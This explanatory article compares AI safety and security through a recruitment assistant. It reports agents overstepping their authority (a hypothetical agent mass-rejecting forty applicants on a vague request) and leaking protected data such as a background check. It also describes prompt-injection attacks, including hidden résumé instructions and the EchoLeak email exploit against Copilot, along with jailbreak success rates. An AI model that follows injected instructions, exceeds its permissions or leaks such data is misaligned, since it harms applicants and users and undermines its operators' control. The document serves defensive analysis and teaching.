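# Safety and security in deployed AI systems: attackers, privacy, bias, reliability, misuse and excessive permissions

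## What do safety and security mean when an AI system is in use?

For any technical system, including an AI system, safety means preventing the system from harming people, property or institutions, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Security means protecting the system, its data and its functions from people who deliberately try to subvert them, whom engineers call adversaries or attackers.

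Aviation, nuclear energy and the chemical industry separated safety from security long before AI. In nuclear treaties, for example, safety came to cover accidents and security came to cover malicious acts, and each developed its own laws and practices for sharing information. AI research adopted much of this split. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) cites two American funding programmes as an example. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded work on defence against adversaries, while a programme at DARPA, the defence research agency, funded that work.

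An AI system can do harm even when no one attacks it. It may reveal private facts (privacy), treat groups unequally (bias), fail where errors cause serious harm (reliability), help a legitimate user do harm (misuse), or use access it should not have had (excess access). A fairly ordinary system can have all five problems and also be attacked.

### A recruitment assistant

A company that receives hundreds of applications for each job might use an AI assistant to read them first. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. It scores résumés against the job's requirements and writes emails to applicants and managers.

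An applicant can attack this assistant by hiding text in the résumé. A human reader is unlikely to notice white letters on a white page, or letters one point high, but the software that extracts text from the file picks them up. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting-software company hireEZ and found hidden material of this sort in about 1% of them. Over 90% of it was plain data, such as lists of skills or invented experience, with no instruction to the model. Instructions are rarer but can work very well. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, and planted requests in the résumé text to change the decision. These requests succeeded about 96% of the time in the worst case, but less than 6% of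 the time once the researchers clearly separated the résumé from the company's own rules.

The same assistant can breach privacy while doing what a colleague asked. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested AI systems in simulated offices. In one task, an HR employee asked for an update on a candidate to send to the hiring manager, using material from Gmail and Google Docs. The system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found the candidate's background-check record and included it in the message, though nobody had asked for it and the manager didn't need it. Across 936 tasks, the twelve systems tested leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of cases. The researchers had worded the requests to encourage needless disclosure, so these rates are a poor guide to how often it happens in an ordinary office.

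Bias is harder to see from any one decision, since each rejection looks reasonable by itself. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, made pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name and asked fourteen models whether to offer a phone interview. The one model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, approved applications with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of Black names. Roy and colleagues found little or no effect of names in their four models. The size and direction of the bias thus depend on which model the company uses, and a preference in either direction is unequal treatment. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which supplies screening software to large employers, must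 face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

An assistant that treats every group alike may still do its job badly. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate and did not reliably decline to choose when candidates were equally qualified. Roy and colleagues found that when they showed a model two résumés side by side, the order significantly changed which one it picked.

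Sometimes the owner of the software intends the harm. The EEOC, the American agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The agency said the company turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. The case ended in a settlement, and iTutorGroup denied all the allegations, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Another firm, Akin Gump, noted that it was unclear what AI the software used, if any. That matters little here, because an employer could give a language model the same rule in one sentence, without breaking into any system.

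Excessive permissions can cause harm even when nobody intends it. Suppose the company lets the assistant change the status of any application and send mail without approval, although its task requires only reading and drafting. A recruiter asks it to "tidy up the shortlist", and it rejects forty people and writes to tell them. This is overreach, meaning an action beyond what the user authorised. People who should not have these powers may also be able to use them through the assistant. In Roy and colleagues' system, an ordinary recruiter may ask for an assessment, but only an HR administrator may waive a requirement, so a request for a waiver is valid from the administrator but a breach from the recruiter. With weak controls, the models complied with about 65% of unauthorised requests from insiders. Explicit permission rules could bring this down to 1%, though in the study's design the surrounding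 software must still enforce permissions on whatever happens next.

### Dividing by intent

People usually distinguish safety from security in one of two ways. Engineers often do it by whether the harm is intended, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or setting. It defines AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

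They explain the difference with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message, *m*, over a noisy line. To catch accidental damage, she adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from *m* by a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation on the message he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who changes the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum for her altered version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve can't produce without the secret key *k* that only Alice and Bob hold. Bob receives an altered message in both cases, but accidental and deliberate changes require different defences.

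The recruitment assistant faces both accidental faults and attacks. A résumé in two columns may reach the model with its lines scrambled, and better text extraction will fix most of that. But an attacker who hides instructions in a résumé will try another trick when the current one stops working.

Lin and colleagues divide a security problem into three parts: an asset, or something of value; an adversary who wants to exploit or damage it; and a vulnerability, a weakness the adversary can use. In the résumé attack, the asset is the assistant's ranking and the adversary is the applicant. The vulnerability is that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company's rules and the applicant's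 text therefore arrive as one stream. The leaked background check involved an asset, and arguably a weakness, but no adversary, so by this definition it is a safety problem.

### Dividing by direction

The other way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) says that safety aims to stop a system from harming its environment, while security aims to stop agents or conditions in the environment from harming the system. Qi and colleagues describe the objectives of the two fields in the same terms. Under this distinction, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a model spreading misleading information is a safety problem, while someone corrupting a model's training data or extracting confidential records from it is a security problem. At least one standards definition also specifies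 the direction. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes *safety* as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside".

One event can involve harm in both directions. The hidden text in a résumé first corrupts the ranking, which harms the system, and then a better candidate loses an interview, which harms a person outside it. Qi and colleagues treat such cases as a causal chain that starts with a security failure and ends with a safety failure, but they add that the first may not lead to the second. They argue that a model's safeguard is itself worth protecting, and that its collapse is a security failure even when the model's advice is useless. This is their reply to critics of research on breaking safeguards, who point out that a model tricked into explaining how to build a bomb tends to give naive and impractical advice. Qi and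 colleagues expect the harm from such a collapse to grow as models become more capable.

The two tests for separating safety from security give the same result in most cases. By both, the hidden résumé text is an attack and the leaked background check is a safety failure. The results differ for the age filter. An employer who sets one up means to exclude older people, so the harm is not "unintended" in the sense of Lin and colleagues. For Khlaaf it is a safety matter, because nobody has attacked the software and the harm runs from the software to the applicants. The broad meaning of safety, which covers harm whatever anyone intended, also includes the age filter.

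Intent can also be hard to determine. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Classifying these cases by direction is clearer because it doesn't require guessing anyone's motives.

### The definitions in the standards

Outside AI, the standard definition of safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft standards. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A safe product may therefore still hurt someone. ISO/IEC recommend the name "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because a buyer could take "safety" as a promise that nothing will go wrong.

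A hospital program that reads X-rays will sometimes misread one because of a flaw in the image, and no amount of work will reduce that chance to zero. The program is safe, in this sense, if the frequency of such errors and the resulting injuries stay within what society accepts for that use. The same program may meet this standard when a radiologist checks its findings but not when it works alone. ISO/IEC also ask designers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that predictable human behaviour will bring about. One example is a radiologist who stops checking the findings after a thousand correct results.

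The ISO/IEC guide defines harm only as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which does not obviously cover losing a job interview. Writers on AI have used broader definitions. Lin and colleagues include harm to institutions, and Khlaaf includes discrimination.

For security, NIST reproduces the definition in American law. Information security is the protection of information and information systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, so as to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* (2024), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, explains each of the three in a line, and each has its counterpart in AI:

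- Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. An attacker breaks it by questioning a model until it reproduces private records from its training data.
- Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy the information. The applicant with the hidden text attacks the integrity of the ranking.
- Availability means timely and reliable access. An attacker can send a model requests that demand so much computation that other users are left waiting.

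Vassilev and colleagues add another goal for attacks on systems that generate text or images. They call it misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

The legal definition depends heavily on the word "unauthorised", because someone has to decide what is authorised. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) measures safety against the risk that a society will tolerate, and security against a policy that the system's owner writes. By that measure, a recruitment assistant that rejects everyone over 60 on its owner's orders may be fully secure.

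### Hazards, attacks and the people responsible

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, and its risk combines the probability and severity of that harm. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is a language model that produces biased text, which disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. Khlaaf rates its severity as "critical", because discrimination or incitement could injure several people, and its likelihood as "occasional", a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. An assessor multiplies the two ratings to rank this hazard against others. The ratings are illustrative and not based on measurements of a real model, and Khlaaf considers determining the true likelihood of such failures an unsolved problem.

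A threat is a possible attack on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Khlaaf accepts that a threat can count as a type of hazard, since an attack may well harm people. But the probability of an attack is hard to estimate, because attackers deliberately target weak spots.

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as sending, buying or deleting things, as well as write. The recruitment assistant is an agent because it can send email. If it could only display a score, a person would have to act on each mistake before it affected anyone else.

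Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker. The prompt is the text that goes into the model. Vassilev and colleagues call the injection direct when the user types it in and indirect when it arrives through a document or web page. Zhang and colleagues also use the term for hidden keywords that contain no instruction, which affects how to interpret their figure of 1%.

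A jailbreak is input designed to get a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is the user, whereas a recruiter who uses an AI system to read an injected résumé doesn't know that anything is wrong.

The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it to use in a product or organisation. OpenAI is a developer, and a company that screens applicants with one of OpenAI's models is a deployer. Deployers often get the model through a software supplier. The European Union's AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer". It classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and deployers of high-risk systems must use them as instructed and assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it.

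### The five concerns, with and without an attacker

None of the five concerns depends on an attacker, so a catalogue of attacks will miss many problems. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, exclude flaws such as inaccuracy from their catalogue when no adversary is involved. But each concern also has a hostile form. Lin and colleagues note, for instance, that an adversary can exploit a predictable bias to aim disinformation. Misuse differs from the other four because it always involves a person who wants something harmful. It doesn't require that person to break in or get around a safeguard, but if they do either, the misuse is also an attack.

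| Concern | What the harm is | Is an attacker needed? | What form the harm takes when there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Personal information reaches someone who should not have it in that setting, as when a hiring manager receives a background check | No | The attacker extracts records from the model, or plants instructions that make an agent send them out |
| Bias | People who differ only in group membership get different treatment | No | The attacker corrupts the training data to disadvantage a group, or exploits a bias that is already there |
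| Reliability | The system gives wrong or inconsistent results where errors are costly | No | The attacker crafts inputs that cause the error on demand, or overloads the system so that it gives no result |
| Misuse | The system serves the harmful purpose of someone entitled to use it, such as an employer with an unlawful age limit | No, though the user may intend the harm | The attacker uses a jailbreak to get help that the safeguards should refuse, or takes over a legitimate user's account |
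| Excess access | An agent does something its user never authorised, because its permissions allowed it | No | The attacker uses prompt injection to turn the agent's permissions to the attacker's own ends |

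## Why does an attacker call for different methods?

Alice's checksum protects her message on a noisy line because noise alters messages at random. Lin and colleagues use a CRC, a common type of checksum. A 32-bit CRC has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly garbled message has roughly a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching its checksum. Eve can alter the message and recalculate the checksum, so her version passes the check every time. A message authentication code of the same length would force her to guess. Engineers make real codes longer because she can guess many times.

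The figure of one in 4.3 billion is correct, but Bob can't use it to judge the risk from Eve. Many of the measurements safety engineers make have the same limit, because a failure rate describes how often a system fails on the inputs that ordinary use produces, while an attacker picks inputs for the damage they do.

### Average loss and worst loss

The two fields try to minimise different things. Let *θ* stand for the settings a designer can choose, *x* for an input, and *L*(*θ*, *x*) for the loss when the system meets that input. The safety objective is:

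min over *θ* of E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*

Here *D* is the pattern of ordinary use and E means the expected, or average, value. Read aloud, the line says: choose the settings that make the average loss as small as possible over the inputs the system is likely to meet. The security objective is:

min over *θ* of max over *x* in *A* of *L*(*θ*, *x*)

*A* is the set of inputs an adversary can send. This line means choosing the settings that make the loss as small as possible, assuming the adversary will pick the most damaging input in *A*.

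Safety engineers multiply the severity of each possible harm, including rare disasters, by its probability in ordinary use. Even if they count a death as a million times worse than a delay, this calculation can underestimate the risk from an attacker, who can raise the probability of that death to one.

Qi and colleagues describe the safety training of language models as average-case work. A developer collects many requests that the model should refuse and trains it to refuse them, which works well on later requests that resemble the collection. Adversarial training aims at the worst case. At each step, the developer searches for the input that does the most damage to the current model and trains on it, so the quality of the search limits how well the training works.

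Suppose an assistant has a fault that makes it reveal another customer's records in response to one ordinary request in a million. The company should expect 10 leaks in ten million requests. It may well miss the fault in testing, since 100,000 ordinary test requests would fail to trigger it about 90% of the time. But an attacker who knows the trigger can cause a thousand leaks with a thousand requests. Qi and colleagues use the same odds to argue that past failure rates are a poor guide to attacks.

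Repetition also helps an attacker. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get a forbidden request through. The chance that it stops all of 100 independent attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

"Independent" means that each attempt has the same 1% chance, whatever happened to the others. Real attempts seldom work like that. Suppose a filter always catches 99 of 100 tricks and always misses the other one. It still stops 99% of attempts chosen at random. An attacker who picks one trick at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, but an attacker who tries every trick once is certain to succeed. The same 99% rate can therefore mean almost any level of protection against a persistent attacker.

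Measurements on real models also differ from what the simple formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for an earlier Anthropic model. A single strong prompt injection attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, while at least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten tries and 63% of the time in 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Some targets were probably much harder than others, so the easy ones fell within a few tries and most later attempts were made on the hard ones.

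But attackers also learn from failure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences with automated attacks that changed tactics over up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so they would have passed a 200-round test.

### Hazard analysis and threat modelling

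Before anyone can minimise a loss, someone has to work out what could go wrong. Safety engineers do this by hazard analysis and security engineers by threat modelling. The details vary between standards, but for the recruitment assistant, which can send mail and change the status of applications, the work would go roughly like this:

| Step | Hazard analysis | Threat modelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the intended use: which jobs, languages and file types the assistant handles, and who checks its work | List what is worth protecting: the ranking, the applicants' files, the power to send mail in the company's name |
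| 2 | List conditions that can lead to harm, such as the ability to send rejections that nobody approved | List who might attack and what they can do: an applicant can submit a file, a recruiter has a login |
| 3 | Rate the severity and likelihood of each hazard | Trace the routes from each attacker to each asset, such as text in a résumé or a stolen password |
| 4 | Decide which risks are tolerable, and add safeguards for the rest, such as approval of each batch of rejections | Choose a defence for each route, such as removing invisible text or the right to send mail |
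| 5 | Watch the rate of harm in use | Attack the defended system, and repeat the work when new attacks appear |

Khlaaf considers it essential to describe a system's intended use. Makers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain, the conditions they designed the car for. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. A general language model has no such boundary, so Khlaaf argues that assessors have to evaluate its risk for each application rather than "in general".

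Threat modelling misses harm that needs no attacker. It would find the hidden text in a résumé, but it has no step for testing whether the assistant favours some names over others, or whether it adds a background check to a message nobody meant to be harmful. Khlaaf also criticises the scoring systems that security teams use to rank problems, because they rate individual weaknesses, often subjectively, and reveal little about flaws in the overall design.

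Hazard analysis can miss failures that an attacker could cause deliberately. An analyst may rate a failure as "improbable" and give it low priority because ordinary use almost never produces it. This gap also matters for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but Qi and colleagues note that it had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity too. Legislation followed in 2022.

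Some older kinds of hazard analysis are also designed to find the wrong sort of failure. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through a machine part by part and work out how each could break. Khlaaf points out that this suits hardware, whose parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of its design. When the recruitment assistant "tidies up the shortlist" by rejecting forty people, no part has broken. The model interpreted the request plausibly, the database recorded the change and the mail server delivered the mail.

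Khlaaf names System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) among the methods for finding such failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it on the principle that accidents come from inadequate control and can happen even when every component works. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a qualified applicant missing out on a job, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who controls what. In this example, the recruiter instructs the assistant, the assistant instructs the mail system, and reports come back up the chain.

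The analyst then takes each instruction in the diagram and asks when it would be unsafe. STPA has four prompts for this, which fit the instruction "send rejections" as follows:

- The assistant sends them when it shouldn't, because the recruiter hasn't decided.
- It fails to send them when it should, and applicants wait for months.
- It sends them at the wrong time, before the interviewers' scores arrive.
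- It carries on for too long, after the recruiter has withdrawn the request.

Last, the analyst looks for the causes of each case. The recruiter may believe that "tidy up" only changes the display, and nothing on the screen corrects that belief until the mail has gone. A preview and a confirmation button would probably fix this, while a better model might not.

Leveson and William Young extended the method to security as STPA-Sec. It keeps the losses, the diagram and the unsafe instructions, but considers deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. For example, the assistant may send a rejection because a rival applicant hid an instruction in a file, or because someone falsified the report that the recruiter had agreed. An analyst can then see that one confirmation button helps against both the careless recruiter and the rival.

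STPA and STPA-Sec have gaps too. They produce no probabilities, so they can't show that the remaining risk is tolerable. They also depend on an accurate diagram of the system, and a language model is hard to diagram because, as Khlaaf observes, its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. STPA-Sec can show that hidden instructions are dangerous, but finding the wording that will get past a particular filter requires people to attack the system. Khlaaf proposes running threat modelling inside a broader safety assessment.

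### Two attacks

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's mail and files. To exploit the flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak, an attacker only had to send an email containing instructions for the assistant. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer the employee's question, it could pass confidential information to the attacker without anyone clicking anything.

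EchoLeak was a working demonstration of prompt injection on a commercial AI product, and nobody is known to have lost data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before researchers published it in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, therefore overstate it slightly when they call it the first known case of prompt injection that caused real data theft in such a product.

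Copilot had several safeguards, including a program that looked for injected instructions and a filter on the links in its answers. Layers like these work very well against accidents. If three safeguards each miss one problem in a hundred, and their misses are independent, only one problem in a million gets past all three. But the researchers found a gap in each safeguard and wrote an email that used those gaps to get past them all, so multiplying the failure rates would not have given that email's chance of getting through.

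According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), any system is exposed to this kind of theft if it can read private data, takes in text from untrusted people and can send data out. Willison had already seen this pattern in a dozen products. A designer can check for these three features without knowing any particular attack, and removing one of them protects the system more than improving a filter that the next email may evade.

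On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the Secret Service attributed the theft to a North Korean group, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). North Korea rejects the accusation.

The attack began in June, according to the Reuters account in The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). An employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. When Binance discovered this, it replaced the device and changed the credentials. That might have been enough after an accident, but the breach had exposed who worked on the team that handles the exchange's wallets, and the hackers tried again. In September they used a fake job interview to compromise another engineer's computer. On October 20 they used that computer and one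 of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. He said the rest of the attack relied on familiar methods, including stolen credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". Segal runs a company that sells protection against suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in the subject of fake interviews, but no obvious one in this point. Neither Segal nor Reuters explains what the hackers got the tool to do, so there is no basis for calling the theft a prompt injection.

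An analyst doing a hazard analysis of the internal tool might ask how often it changes an engineer's machine by mistake. An analyst building a threat model would ask what someone with an engineer's stolen computer could do with the tool, and only that question covers what happened on October 20. Binance also said that it had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If the theft was the only one to get through, the exchange stopped about 98% of them and still lost control of $6.3 billion, of which it later froze about $2.85 billion.

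The hackers also interfered with the investigation. Greig reports that, according to Binance's chief executive, they used a self-destruct mechanism to erase their tools and traces. Accident investigators may also lack evidence, but usually not because someone planned to remove it.

### A broken defence can still prevent accidents

Security researchers tend to dismiss a defence once a single attack gets past it. Qi and colleagues think this standard suits security but not safety. Training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs both reduce accidental harm, even though determined attackers get round them. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that a defence attackers had already beaten still made an image recognition system considerably more robust to common distortions of the picture.

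Suppose that, without any safeguard, the recruitment assistant would put a background check in the wrong email 1,000 times a year. The company adds a filter that looks for the standard headings of such reports, and it catches 900 of these emails. An attacker who can make the assistant reword the report will get past the filter every time. If the company scraps the filter for that reason, accidental leaks will rise from 100 a year to 1,000, but advertising the filter as "90% protection" would mislead anyone worried about attackers.

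The company therefore needs two tests. To test for accidents, it should run a large sample of ordinary requests and count the failures. To test against attacks, it should give skilled people or an AI system full knowledge of the filter and let them change their approach after each failed attempt. It should record whether they get through, how many attempts they need and what resources they use. A good result on the attack test doesn't guarantee a good result on ordinary work, and an agent may overstep its instructions more often under everyday pressure than under attack.

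Developers' reports don't always make clear which kind of test they ran. Khlaaf notes that in cybersecurity, "red teaming" means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers often use the term for probing a model to see if it produces harmful text, which is closer to what other engineers call stress testing.

A fixed list of old attacks is also a weak test of security, because developers can train against it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 7,826 harmful aims. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed. Most successful jailbreaks came from programs that revised their requests after seeing the model's answers.

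### How well current models resist prompt injection

Models have become fairly hard to fool with a single prompt injection, but none is reliably safe from someone who keeps trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Participants could see the whole conversation, which most real attackers can't, so their task was easier.

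*INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests from October, gives a higher average. An AI judge classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, and a stricter automatic check put the figure at 15.4%. Its tasks and definition of success differ from the competition's, so the gap doesn't mean that models became more vulnerable during the year.

Neither set of results suggests that more capable models are automatically safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The competition's organisers found that a model's family and the way its developer trained it mattered more than its general ability. Test conditions can also lower the success rate. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 3.2% of *INFUSE* runs, largely because a spending limit cut the runs short.

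An attack's chance of success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases. With the safeguards on, the figure for 200 attempts was still 57.1%. A company that asks only how secure a model is may therefore get an answer that doesn't apply to its own product.

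Resistance also depends on who is attacking, and attackers now have AI too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), researchers used a series of Google models, up to Gemini 4 Argon, to write the injections. The defending models resisted less well as the attacking models became more capable, and the researchers concluded that prompt injection remains unsolved. On 80 scenarios from an older benchmark, an existing automated attack succeeded in 2, while a version of the researchers' attack succeeded in 6 with no more than 25 queries to the defending model. A product that passed its security test a year ago may therefore fail today, even if it hasn't changed.

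Filtering the model's output stopped the 500-round attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that this filtering let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The attackers were trying to make a model disclose protected information, which a separate program can look for before the answer goes out. It would be much harder to write a program that recognises an unfair ranking or a rejection the recruiter never intended.

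## How can an AI system breach privacy when nobody attacks it?

A program that scans a model's output works best on information that no outsider should ever see, such as a password. Most personal information is harder to protect this way, because only some people are allowed to see it. The recruiters were allowed to read the background check, but the recruitment assistant breached privacy by sending it to the hiring manager. This leak began with a colleague's ordinary request, whereas EchoLeak required an email from an outsider.

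### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains such cases. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may share with a doctor but would not expect to reach a bank's loan officer.

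The theory describes every flow by five parameters:

- The subject is the person the information is about.
- The sender passes the information on.
- The recipient gets it.
- The type of information might be a diagnosis, a salary or a home address.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty.

A change in any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. In the hiring case from Guo and colleagues, the agent worked for Maya Chen, an invented recruiting coordinator, and the manager, Ethan Brooks, wanted the update before a hiring meeting. The background check concerned an applicant, Julian Mercer, who had disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour during pre-employment screening. The compliance staff were still waiting for guidance on how to treat it.

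| Parameter | When Julian discloses his record | When the agent sends the update |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Julian | Julian |
| Sender | Julian | The agent, acting for Maya |
| Recipient | Recruiting and compliance staff | Ethan |
| Type of information | A criminal record | A criminal record |
| Transmission principle | For a compliance review | To help Ethan prepare for a meeting |

Both flows have the same subject and type of information, so a rule based only on those two would either allow both or block both. It was appropriate for Ethan to learn Julian's interview stage, his experience and what his references thought of him, but not his criminal record, partly because Ethan might hold it against Julian before compliance had decided whether it should count.

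The theory only gives an answer where people agree on the norms. To find such cases, Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each piece of information in three roles, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They treated an item as protected only if all three agreed. Even in the unconcerned role, the model judged that the manager should not see Julian's record. A human who checked 157 protected items agreed with the model on 94.3% of them. The disagreements included whether a hotel's staff may learn a guest's personal preferences, which could help them give better service, and whether a scholarship committee may see a student's detailed academic history.

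### How often agents leak

Guo and colleagues tested twelve systems built from eight models and four software frameworks, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked least often, in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's own framework leaked most often, in 94.4%.

None of the requests that encouraged disclosure explicitly mentioned protected information. Maya originally asked for a short summary of where each candidate stood. In the rewritten request, she asked for the "source wording" of anything about a candidate that affected where they stood, which an agent could easily take to include a criminal record. The researchers also kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something, so the leak rates are probably higher than they would be on unselected tasks. Using a different model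 to select the tasks might also have changed the differences between systems.

Agents protected some types of information much better than others. On average they leaked 17.1% of protected credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They also violated the American law on education records more often than the one on health records. Agents apparently recognise information that is sensitive almost everywhere, but often miss information that is sensitive only in a particular setting. The human checker sometimes thought sharing personal preferences was fine, so some of those leaks may not be real breaches.

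How often a system leaks depends on the framework as well as the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in the OpenClaw framework, 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code. Repeated use also raises the chance of a leak. When each task was run five times in Claude Code, Opus 5 leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks. A system that handles a request properly once may therefore leak when it receives the same request again.

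*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can pass on what a colleague needs while holding back the rest. Its 125 office tasks normally included four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not get. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 leaked at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. They leaked more in messages to superiors than to subordinates.

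Agents that conveyed more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but largely because it left things out. It conveyed only 53% of what recipients needed. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations between two agents. They conclude that the link between doing the task and leaking is a structural feature of current systems. They also found that leakage rose up to threefold when a conversation lasted six turns instead of one.

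That conclusion goes too far, since Sharma and colleagues tested only open-weight models from two families. Agents that do about the same amount of useful work can differ greatly in how much they leak. In *CI-Work*, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 both conveyed about 95% of the necessary information, but GPT-4.1 committed violations in 25.9% of cases and Grok-3 in 50.9%. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, all twelve systems completed at least 93% of their tasks, but the highest leakage rate was almost three times the lowest.

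A customer is unlikely to notice a leak, because the agent's work usually looks fine. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of about six related tasks involving mail, calendars and notes. Between 86% and 92% of the leaks occurred on tasks that the agent completed successfully. The chance of a leak also grows with the number of tasks. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got through 89.5% of individual tasks without a detected leak. If tasks were independent, it would get through six in a row 51% of the time (0.895^6), and it got through 52.9% of whole sequences. The worst model, Kimi K2, got through 13.0% of sequences.

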